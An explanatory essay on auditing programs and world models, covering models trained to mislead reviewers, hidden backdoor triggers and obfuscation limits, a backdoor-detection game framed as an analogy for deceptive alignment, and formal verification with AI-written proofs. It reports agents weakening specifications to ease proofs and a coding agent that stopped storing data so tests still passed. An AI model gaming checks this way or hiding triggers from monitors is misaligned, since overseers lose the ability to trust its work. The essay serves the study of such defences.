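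Those programs evolved to pass an automatic test, with no selection for misleading a reader. Programs that cheat on tests are sometimes easy to recognize from their text. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a repair system that "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in it was out of order. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), 453 AI-written programs for graphics processors had passed hidden correctness tests and appeared to run faster than a standard version. An audit of their source code, with two language models as judges, still led to six confirmed cheats. These programs had been selected for speed, not for hiding cheats from readers, and the audit may have missed some.

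Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closer to testing selection by reviewers. They trained a language model to write programs that passed two simple tests, as a stand-in for the quick checks that people make. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before the training and 47.9% of those written after it, although the training hardly increased how often the model's programs were correct. The new programs looked no clearer, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

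Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in this experiment, reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training software had cut short about a third of the programming problems, so the model often lacked information it needed. It also limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code. In a separate question-answering task, the model usually saw too little of a story to answer questions about it. When they corrected this and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of cheating disappeared. They did not rerun the programming task or the tests with people, so the size of the effect on programs remains uncertain. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

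*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) shows that a search can find models that are readable but misleading. In the paper's scenario, a company makes decisions with an unfair model and wants to show an auditor a fairer-looking one. An algorithm searches through short lists of if-then rules for ones that mostly agree with the real model but treat two groups more equally. If the real model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a rule list that makes the same decisions but approves 20 more women agrees with it in 90% of cases and shows no gap between the groups. Each rule may be clear, but the list misdescribes how the company decides. Here the company misleads the auditor deliberately, but a search that rewarded readable models for looking fair could select a misleading one without anyone intending it.

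None of these experiments rewarded a search for producing world models that people approved after reading them, so the strength of the effect in that case is unknown. Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding a model for its accuracy on observations held out from the search, and by keeping the auditor's verdict out of the reward. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. If developers return a rejected world model to the same search, the rejection can guide the search. Later versions should therefore go to reviewers whose verdicts did not shape them.

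## What the text reveals that testing cannot

Because code can mislead its readers, an auditor might be tempted to ignore the source text and judge a program only by running it. But testing can miss behavior that anyone would notice in the text. Suppose someone gives the tank function a third input, a 64-bit maintenance code, and adds two lines at the start of its body:

```python
    if code == 7316254409182736455:
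        return level + 50
```

A reader sees at once that this code adds 50 litres, whatever the pump and the drain are doing. An auditor with black-box access can run the function on chosen inputs but can't see its text, so they have to guess the code. The function passes every test until they do, which takes about 2⁶³ tries on average because there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities. At a billion tries per second, that is some 292 years.

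White-box access, meaning access to the full text as well as the ability to run the program, doesn't always reveal the number. Websites have a similar problem with passwords, since anyone who steals a list of passwords can use them. A site can instead store the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the site applies the same function and compares the results. The tank function could likewise apply a one-way function to `code` and compare the result with a stored value.

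A reader of that version learns that the function has a special input but not which one, and finding it takes as many tries as before. A thousand computers sharing the work could finish in under four months, so someone hiding a number this way would choose a longer one. The reader is still much better off than the tester, because a water tank has no obvious need for a secret code, and an auditor can reject the function or delete the two lines without learning the number.

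### Is running a program all that anyone can do with it?

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether any program can be rewritten so that its text reveals nothing beyond its behavior. They define an obfuscator as a program that takes another program and returns a version that behaves the same and is at most moderately longer and slower. The new text must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient algorithm can work out from it, another efficient algorithm could work out just by running the program.

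There was some reason to think an obfuscator could make a program's text reveal no more than running the program does. Programmers know how easily code becomes unintelligible, and the halting problem and Rice's theorem seem to suggest that the only useful thing to do with a program is to run it. Barak and colleagues called this idea highly speculative, then proved that no obfuscator can meet their definition of obfuscation for every program.

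The proof starts with two programs that use a pair of long secret numbers, *a* and *b*, chosen at random. Program C returns *b* if its input is *a* and 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program's text as input, runs that program on *a* for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

A tester who can only run C and D learns almost nothing, because C returns 0 unless the tester guesses *a*, and D returns 0 unless the tester gives it a program that turns *a* into *b*. If someone replaced C with a program that always returns 0, the tester would almost certainly never notice. A reader who has C's text can check by giving it to D, which returns 1 for the real C and 0 for the replacement. The tester can't do this without C's text. The reader doesn't need to understand either program, and the check works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them, because the scrambled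 C still turns *a* into *b* and the scrambled D still recognizes any program that does.

Barak and colleagues then combined the pair into a single program and strengthened the result. They showed that if one-way functions exist, so does a family of programs with two properties. An efficient algorithm can reconstruct the full original text of any member from the text of any program that behaves like it, but a tester cannot predict one particular bit of information about that original text noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

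They admit that these programs are somewhat contrived, and obfuscation can still work for more limited purposes. For example, they note that earlier researchers had already found a kind of obfuscator for programs that return 1 for a single secret input and 0 for all others. The scrambled check in the tank function is such a program.

### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to circuits, which are loop-free programs with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs, because trying every input eventually answers any question about their behavior. Barak and colleagues therefore asked whether a similar theorem limits what people can quickly learn about circuits, where "quickly" means the same as it does in P versus NP.

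The simplest version of such a theorem is false, because whether a circuit returns 0 when all its inputs are 0 is a non-trivial semantic property that a single run can decide. Barak and colleagues instead conjectured that if a fast algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's text, another fast algorithm can decide it by running the circuit on chosen inputs, knowing only its size. This conjecture, which they called the "scaled-down Rice's theorem", formalizes the idea that the only useful thing to do with a program is to run it.

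The maintenance code doesn't contradict the conjecture. A reader can easily find the code when the number is visible, but the conjecture is about methods that give the right answer for every circuit, including those that hide such a number well.

Barak and colleagues also considered promise problems, in which an algorithm has to answer correctly only for a certain collection of circuits. They proved that the conjecture is false for these problems if one-way functions exist. In their counterexample, each circuit in the collection behaves exactly like some member of the family whose original text a reader can reconstruct, and the algorithm must decide whether the hard-to-predict bit of information about that text is 1. This property is semantic because circuits with the same behavior lead back to the same original. A reader can reconstruct the original and find the bit, but a tester, who only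 runs the circuit, has to guess.

This result may be more relevant to auditors than the original conjecture, because auditors usually know something about the kind of program they are judging. It proves that someone reading a program can sometimes learn something about its behavior that they couldn't learn by testing it efficiently, even when the program's author has done everything possible to hide it.

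The paper left the original conjecture open, and nobody has proved it since. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP. A tester has no fast way to find out whether a circuit ever returns True, so if the conjecture is true, there is no fast way to find out from the circuit's text either.

The Black-Box Hypothesis is that any property of a circuit's behavior that can be determined quickly by reading the circuit can also be determined quickly by testing it. The hypothesis would be hard to prove, and in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) give evidence that it would be hard to disprove too. They studied properties that can depend on a circuit's output for any one of a huge number of inputs. One such property is whether a circuit ever returns True. If a circuit always returns False, changing any single output changes the answer. Testing is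 slow for these properties because the tester has to check all those inputs. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that if reading were fast for such a property, there would also be a way to determine whether a circuit ever returns True that is much faster than trying every input. Their proof doesn't cover every way the hypothesis might fail.

Part of their evidence was that this would disprove a version of the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that solving 3SAT, a related problem about formulas, takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that an OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 by finding a faster algorithm. This somewhat weakens the evidence. But translating a circuit into a 3SAT formula normally adds a variable for each gate (a single "and", "or" or "not"), so the new algorithm may not help with circuits that have many more gates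 than inputs.

Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, described the hypothesis as still a major open problem, but they proved versions of it for weaker readers. For example, a reader that is a circuit of moderate size with a fixed number of layers can't decide any non-trivial semantic property of circuits in general. The proof uses a circuit that resembles the `combined` program behind Rice's theorem. It first does a calculation too hard for the reader, then behaves like one of two other circuits depending on the result. A reader that could determine which of the two it behaves like would have done the hard calculation. More recently, *Fine-Grained Complexity via Quantum Natural Proofs* (2025) relied on a similar unproven conjecture for quantum computers.

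### Hiding everything except behavior

Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal that their proof doesn't rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no fast algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart.

One way to achieve this is to go through all circuits of that size in alphabetical order and return the first one with the right behavior. Two circuits that behave the same way then produce identical texts, so the output doesn't show how the original was written. This search would take far too long, but it shows that the definition can be satisfied.

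The definition covers only circuits that behave identically. But Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient obfuscator of this kind would hide the differences between any two circuits about as well as any other efficient obfuscator could, if the circuits are first padded to a suitable size. Such an obfuscator would remove the clues an auditor could find in the way a program is written, such as a suspicious constant or a branch with no clear purpose. Anything the auditor could still find out quickly would depend only on the program's behavior and size.

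In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2020), it was the first whose security follows from well-established assumptions. Each of the four assumptions is that a certain problem is very hard to solve. One problem, called learning with errors, is to solve a large system of linear equations after someone has added small random errors to the results. The second is similar, except that most of the results are exact and a few are completely wrong. The third comes from a type of algebra that cryptographers already use, and the fourth is to distinguish the output of a very simple generator from random bits.

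Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a proof would also settle P versus NP. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) still includes the existence of a secure obfuscator among its assumptions. Aaronson reports that AI companies have begun to investigate whether their newest models can break important cryptographic methods, so assumptions like these may soon face harder tests.

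Auditors are unlikely to meet this kind of obfuscation soon, because it is far from practical. PSE lists the roadmap for *Machina iO*, its project to build a usable version, as 10% complete. The methods available today are much weaker. In a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation, attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

### A game of hidden triggers

The maintenance code is an example of a backdoor, a change that makes a program behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the problem of detecting one into a game between an attacker and a defender:

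1. The attacker chooses an original program that answers yes or no, and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger, using those probabilities.
3. The attacker writes a changed program that gives a different answer for the trigger but almost always agrees with the original.
4. The defender receives either the original program with a random input, or the changed program with the trigger, and has to say which.

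The defender has the full text and can run the program on other inputs, while the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Christiano and colleagues also give the defender the trigger, because Shafi Goldwasser and others had shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who has only the program cannot detect some backdoors. The game represents a monitor that examines each input as it arrives.

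The timing of the random choice also matters. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original program, the original could contain a special case for that trigger, and the attacker could change the program by moving the special case to another random input. With or without the change, the defender would see a program with a special case for some unrelated input, and could only guess whether the attacker had changed it.

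A defender with unlimited computing time can often win without reading the program's text. The defender runs the program on random inputs, uses the results to predict what a typical program of that kind would output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

How well this defense works depends on how varied the possible programs are. Christiano and colleagues measure this variety by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the programs can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the dimension is 1,000 and the attacker may change the answer to one input in ten million, the defender can win at least 99.85% of the time. A defender who also used the text could reduce the error rate by at most a constant factor.

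The prediction method behind this result takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn a class of programs from examples, there is also a fast defense for that class. But Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, there is no fast defense for circuits in general. The attacker can change a circuit's answer for one input so that no fast defender, even with the complete text and the trigger, does noticeably better than a coin toss.

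A defender may be able to prevent harm from a backdoor without detecting it. Christiano and colleagues describe related work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others in which the defender replaces the program's answer with one that is accurate on average. The defender needs only black-box access, but the method works only for limited classes of functions, such as those that are almost linear.

### Counting the questions in a decision tree

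The text is more useful when the program is a decision tree. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the input is a row of bits, and each node checks whether one bit is 0 or 1. The results lead to a leaf, which contains the output. To defend against backdoors, one can count the different bits checked on the way to the leaf (the leaf's depth) and raise an alarm if the number is unusually high.

In a tree with 1,000 leaves and equally likely 64-bit inputs, a random input has a 50% chance at each question of following the path to a given leaf. It therefore reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 with probability 1/2³⁰. The tree has at most 1,000 leaves at that depth or deeper, so the chance of reaching any of them is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million.

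Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 10 in the original tree and one at depth 12 in the changed tree, and these leaves hold different answers. Together, the two paths test at most 22 bits. Any input that matches the trigger on those bits follows the same two paths, so the trees give different answers for it too. The trees therefore differ on at least one input in 4.2 million, or more than 4 trillion inputs in total.

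To change the answer for only one input, an attacker must therefore make the two paths cover all 64 bits. If the original leaf is at depth 29 or less, the new leaf must be at depth 35 or more. The attacker can't make the original leaf deep, because the trigger is random and the original tree is already fixed. A defender who raises the alarm at depth 30 or more will be wrong at most about once in a million games, whichever program they receive.

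Counting the questions takes no longer than running the tree once. A tester could also win this game by running the tree on many chosen inputs to learn how it normally behaves, so the text speeds up the defense here but isn't essential. The text matters much more when nobody has supplied the trigger. A reader can go through the 1,000 leaves, pick out the deep ones and see exactly which inputs lead to them, while a tester has to guess among 2⁶⁴ inputs. Some deep leaves may be legitimate, but the reader knows which ones to ask about.

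### Where the count fails

The calculation assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. A medical decision tree might contain thirty questions whose answers nearly always occur together, so ordinary patients would reach a deep leaf and set off the alarm.

An attacker who can choose the trigger can also avoid detection. Suppose the original tree contains an emergency stop for one rare combination of 40 bits. The attacker can remove the stop and use that combination as the trigger. The changed tree may then reach its answer after only a few questions, so the count would not look unusual.

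It is also hard to extend the method to other kinds of programs. For a formula made of "and" and "or", a defender might check whether any part receives a combination of values that would be very unlikely for a random input. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this check. With four inputs, it compares these two formulas:

```python
original = x4 and x3
changed = (((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3
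```

The original and changed formulas disagree only when `x1`, `x2` and `x3` are true and `x4` is false. Longer formulas with the same pattern can have any number of inputs and still differ from their originals for only one combination of input values. With random inputs, every "and" and "or" in the changed formula still receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no single part looks suspicious. A reader can see the trick by rewriting the changed formula as "`x1`, `x2` and `x3` are all true, or `x3` and `x4` are both true". With many inputs, the part before "or" requires a long list of inputs to be true at once, which almost never happens by chance. How much a reader can see may therefore depend on which of several equivalent texts they have.

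Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training but not otherwise. The original program corresponds to a cooperative system, the changed program to a deceptive one, and the trigger to a situation in which the deceptive system misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the usefulness of the results depends on how strong this analogy is.

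Its main weakness is that the trigger is random, whereas the situations in which a deceptive system misbehaves would depend on the system's design and training data. Christiano and colleagues are also dissatisfied with defenses that rely on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a program reaches its answer, as counting questions does, but they have few examples.

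They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the cryptographic backdoor in their result about circuits, although a trained network may be hard to read for other reasons. Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of the training process. This information could matter a great deal, because a defender who had the secret key the attacker used could easily detect even the cryptographic backdoor.

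## Proving a property instead of reading for it

An auditor who has read the tank function and found no hidden trigger still has to find out whether any order of pump settings can take the water past 90 litres. The auditor can settle this with a short proof, but not with any number of test runs.

### Why the water stops at 87

The level never exceeds 87 litres. It starts at 0. If it is at most 80 at the start of a step, the pump adds at most 7, so the step ends at 87 or below. If it is between 81 and 87, the drain is open, and the level falls by 3 with the pump on or by 10 with the pump off. So no step that starts at 87 or below can end above 87.

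"The level is at most 87" is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The proof covers one step at a time, without listing any runs. It also covers either pump setting at every step, so it holds no matter what operates the pump.

The tank does reach this limit. With the pump always on, the level is 84 after twelve steps, then rises and falls until it first reaches 87 at step 21. Testing all 4,096 twelve-step series would have given a maximum of 84.

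The proof also helps predict the effect of changes. If the drain's threshold is T instead of 80, the same argument shows that the level cannot exceed T + 7. Any threshold up to 83 therefore keeps the tank within its limit of 90.

### Checking every state

A program called a model checker can settle the same question without an invariant. It starts from the initial state, works out every state that one step can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Because it records the states it has already reached, it can cover endless runs in a finite number of steps. The tank has at most 88 levels, from 0 to 87, with two actions each, so there are at most 176 cases to check. Only 28 of the levels can occur.

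Now suppose the drain responds one step late, to the level at the start of the previous step:

```python
def next_level(level, previous, pump_on):
    change = 0
    if pump_on:
        change = change + 7
    if previous > 80:
        change = change - 10
    return level + change
```

This version is about as easy to read as the original, and with the pump always on, the level also reaches 84 at step 12. In step 13 the drain responds to 77, the level at the start of step 12, so it stays shut and the level rises to 91. A model checker that looks for the shortest failure returns this run as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm with thirteen additions.

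Some longer failures are worse than the shortest one. If the water reaches exactly 80 while the drain is shut, the next two steps can take it to 87 and then 94, and some pump settings do lead there. The level never goes higher, but "the level is at most 94" is not enough to prove this, because it would allow a level of 94 to follow a level of 70, and the pump would then take the water to 101. The proof also needs the fact that a level above 87 only follows a level above 80. Together, the two facts form an invariant that every step preserves.

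Finding such extra facts is a large part of proving things about bigger programs. Donaldson (2026) notes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that people find it hard to come up with these facts, but a machine can easily check a suggested one.

Model checkers have a different difficulty, which Donaldson calls the "infamous state explosion problem". Ten independent tanks like the original would have up to 88¹⁰ combinations of levels, about 28 billion billion. Model checkers can handle some very large systems by treating many states as a group, skipping states equivalent to ones they have checked, or leaving out details. None of these methods works for every system.

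### Tools that answer "unknown"

A static analysis tool examines a program's text without running it. The tool is sound if every program it reports as safe is safe, even if it returns "unknown" for some safe programs.

One simple method tracks only the lowest and highest value each variable can have. Suppose the tool has established that the tank's level is between 0 and 87. After the two `if` statements in the original function, `change` is between −10 and 7. The tool adds the two ranges and gets a next level between −10 and 94. Because the method tracks each variable separately, it doesn't record that `change` can be 7 only when the level is at most 80. The tool therefore can't confirm that the level stays below the limit of 90, although it always does.

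A more careful tool would analyze the two cases separately. Levels from 0 to 80 lead to levels from 0 to 87, and levels from 81 to 87 lead to levels from 71 to 84, which proves the limit. But more careful tools take longer, and Donaldson notes that a tool that keeps adding detail to remove false alarms may never finish.

A sound tool can raise false alarms, so an alarm doesn't prove that a program is faulty unless it comes with a genuine counterexample. Many everyday bug-finding tools are deliberately unsound because programmers would ignore a tool that raised too many false alarms. An auditor needs to know whether a clean report came from a sound tool.

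### What the seL4 proof assumes

The best-known proof about working software is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). Its developers used a proof assistant to show that about 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. According to Donaldson, the proof is around 165,000 lines long.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost at about 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22 person-years, probably because it counts more of the work. Donaldson reports that the team later needed around a person-year to update the proof after adding one feature.

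Ammann (2026) reports in *Safeguarded AI* that components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

But the proof depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. On ARM processors, these include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of startup code. It assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof that secrets do not leak doesn't cover timing leaks, such as when an operation takes longer for some secrets than for others.

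On some processors, seL4's developers have also checked the compiled program against the C code. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which Thompson's attack exploited. The tank proof has assumptions too, so it doesn't cover a pump that adds 8 litres or rain that falls into the tank.

A proof also relies on the program that checks it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, that the proof assistant Lean accepted. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, said the disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem.

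Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, and in September they fixed three more such bugs that AI testing had found. A second, independent checker did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the July bug and a different bug in the second checker. seL4's developers still consider the assumptions a much more likely source of trouble than the checker.

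### What AI has changed

Until recently, proofs took so much work to write that this approach was limited to small and unusually important programs. Donaldson, who moved from proving programs correct to testing them because proofs were so hard to scale, thinks the best language models of late 2025 were a turning point. Nobody has to trust the proofs and invariants a model suggests, because the checker rejects the bad ones. He doubts that AI will change the limits of model checking as much, since a more capable language model cannot reduce the number of states.

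The clearest comparison with seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which uses AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. One theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors. The theorem holds even when several processors run at the same time and when the power is cut at any moment. It applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

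The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, compared with roughly $3 million for seL4 at $350 per line. The smaller figure understates the project's cost because it excludes rented computers and the two researchers' time. The researchers typed more than 6,000 prompts and had to design most of the important abstractions themselves, because the agents were bad at this.

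The work uncovered eleven bugs in xv6's code. In one, creating too many links to a file made a counter overflow to a negative number, and removing a link could then crash the kernel. Proofs also became much easier to maintain. After a change to xv6, an agent typically needed about 35 minutes to repair them, though one change took 12 hours.

Other projects point the same way:

- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of those proofs in the title.
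- *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents both wrote and proved, and estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. Some defects still escaped the proofs.
- In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of a proof that a processor design follows its specification. Proofs of this kind could replace some of the assumptions that software proofs make about hardware.

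### Proving the wrong thing

A checker can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

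In that case the mistake makes the statement impossible to prove, so someone would notice. A mistake that makes a safety specification easier to prove is more dangerous. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a theorem that files would survive a crash, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it established nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether the project was finished. They have since proved a theorem that covers files saved before a restart.

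Agents can also cause such mistakes. Early in Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier. The researchers partly addressed this by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, to show agents which files to leave alone. They could also tolerate errors in most intermediate specifications, because the meaning of the final theorem does not depend on them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) assumes that an agent may weaken a specification until it is trivial, so it includes human review of specifications among the things its system has to trust.

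Tests can leave out a requirement too. Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if someone had written down that the database must keep the data it receives.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach for AI systems that act in the world. It requires a world model and a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

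For the tank, the world model is `next_level`, the specification is the limit of 90 litres, and the AI system is the planner that operates the pump. The original tank is safe with any planner, even a neural network that nobody can read, but with the delayed drain, safety depends on the planner. One solution is a gatekeeper, a component that blocks actions unless they are provably safe. If it keeps the pump off whenever the level is above 83, the water can never pass 90, whatever the planner outputs.

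The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution, but it need not be complete. The tank proof, for example, works even if we know only that the pump adds between 0 and 7 litres of water per step.

People could write a world model of this kind, or agents could learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic version of it that tools can check. The agents would also measure how much the two differ.

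### Can anyone write down the world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they had them, a prover would also need accurate data about starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

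The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that proving a molecule harmless to people would require knowledge that nobody has, including what much of human DNA and RNA does. The speaker welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but does not think they can replace other work on AI safety. He also expects that systems restricted to provable software could not compete with generally capable AI.

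Defenders of the approach accept many of these practical difficulties, but they expect AI to make both attackers and mathematical tools much more powerful, so the slow progress of the past may be a poor guide to the future. The xv6 results support this reply for software, but they do little to answer Dickson's objection, which is about the physical world.

Another reply is to turn parts of an AI system into software that tools can check. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. Researchers used an automated method to derive from it a Python program that did the same thing, then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers only the Python program, so applying it to the network would require evidence that the two always give the same output.

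Cautious limits answer part of Dickson's objection, because a proof may need only a few facts about the world. An engineer can measure the most a pump will ever deliver. Nobody knows how to set a similar limit on what a persuasive message will do to its reader, or even how to define the harm precisely. The approach is therefore most promising where a few measurable quantities determine whether a system is safe.

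### Where ARIA's programme stands

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has moved toward software. It is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple originally led it, and Ammann now directs it. According to Ammann, the first plan was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

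In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the money to proof tools. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that he now expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive soon without the plan. ARIA later also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure.

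Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, still hopes to extend its methods to energy grids and medical devices. ARIA attributes the change of plan to rapid progress in AI, not to arguments like Dickson's. But it has put cybersecurity first, and proofs about software are the part of the approach critics accept most readily.

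### Who still has to read

Verification tools need a program to have an exact meaning, but they don't need clear names. If someone renamed `level` to `x1` and `pump_on` to `x2`, the tank would have the same 28 reachable levels and the same proof would work. A model checker couldn't use a clear English description of the tank unless someone translated it into a formal language.

Names can also matter to tools because some verifiers rely on automatic solvers that search for a proof using rules of thumb. Donaldson reports that merely renaming variables or reordering statements can make a proof that used to succeed fail or run out of time. These edits change the solver's search but not the program's meaning. Amazon Web Services has had this problem with code it had already verified.

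Readability matters more to someone deciding whether a proof establishes the right property. Nobody needs to read the 1.6 million lines that prove the xv6 theorem. But to know exactly what the theorem about typed commands means, a reader would have to understand a 21,000-line model of the processor and about 4,600 lines of definitions, of which about 1,600 describe what the system may print and related conditions. The definitions alone are more than two thirds as long as the kernel.

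Ammann expects this problem to grow as AI writes more proofs, because trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions that people must examine. People may overlook gaps in a specification just as they overlook flaws in code. For example, the specification "the level never exceeds 90" allows a negative level, much as the vacation program allowed a negative number of days.

Donaldson therefore recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them, for example by trying a program that ought to fail. A controller that never turns the pump on keeps the level at 0 and passes the tank's specification, so an auditor who wants the tank to supply water would know that a requirement is missing.

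## From readable parts to the behavior of a whole agent

The proof that the tank never holds more than 87 litres applies to any planner, so it doesn't show what a particular planner will do with the pump. An agent combines a world model with a planner and a goal, and someone can read every rule in the model and still mispredict what the agent will do. The rules may interact in ways the reader has not considered, their names may be misleading, and the goal may not be in the model.

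### Transistors and trained networks

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that interpretability is not composable, meaning that people may understand every piece of a system while nobody understands the whole. He uses his own knowledge as an example. He knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, and how to write a compiler that translates Python into instructions for that processor. He can also program and train a neural network from scratch. He therefore understands all the low-level pieces of a trained network and how they connect, but he does not really understand what goes on inside one.

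His list leaves out the weights, which come from the training data. Adding them wouldn't help much, because each weight is only a number that the network multiplies by another number, and that is easy to understand too.

Wentworth argues against the hope that AI can be made safe by dividing it into very small parts, for example by hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one little circuit each. A person could watch every logic gate in a computer and confirm that none did anything suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously. As the number of parts grows, combining what people know about them becomes a larger share of the difficulty.

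A commenter replied that those who favor dividing up problems believe people can choose clear parts that make a clear whole, not that clear parts always do. The commenter's examples were chip factories and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The commenter agreed that combining the parts is the central problem but considered it closer to engineering than research, and worried more that equally powerful systems that nobody can interpret might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that people understand even chip factories and the Linux kernel well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

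Engineers succeed partly because they design each part so that a short description of it holds in any system that uses it. A programmer can ignore voltages because chip designers made sure that a gate outputs a clean 0 or 1. Some safety properties carry over from parts to wholes in the same way. If every step of a program keeps a tank at or below 87 litres, any number of steps will too. Harmlessness does not carry over, because whether one rule causes harm may depend on what the other rules do.

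### Half a million pairs

Suppose a world model has 1,000 rules and a reader needs a minute to understand each one. Reading them all would take less than 17 hours. But there are 499,500 pairs of rules that might interact (1,000 × 999 / 2), and spending a minute on each pair would take about four years of full-time work. There are also more than 166 million groups of three.

Two sensible rules can combine badly. Suppose one rule moves 10 litres from tank A to tank B whenever A holds more than 70, and another moves 10 litres back whenever B holds more than 70. Each rule keeps a tank from getting too full. If A starts with 75 litres and B with 68, the first rule changes the levels to 65 and 78, the second changes them back, and the cycle repeats forever.

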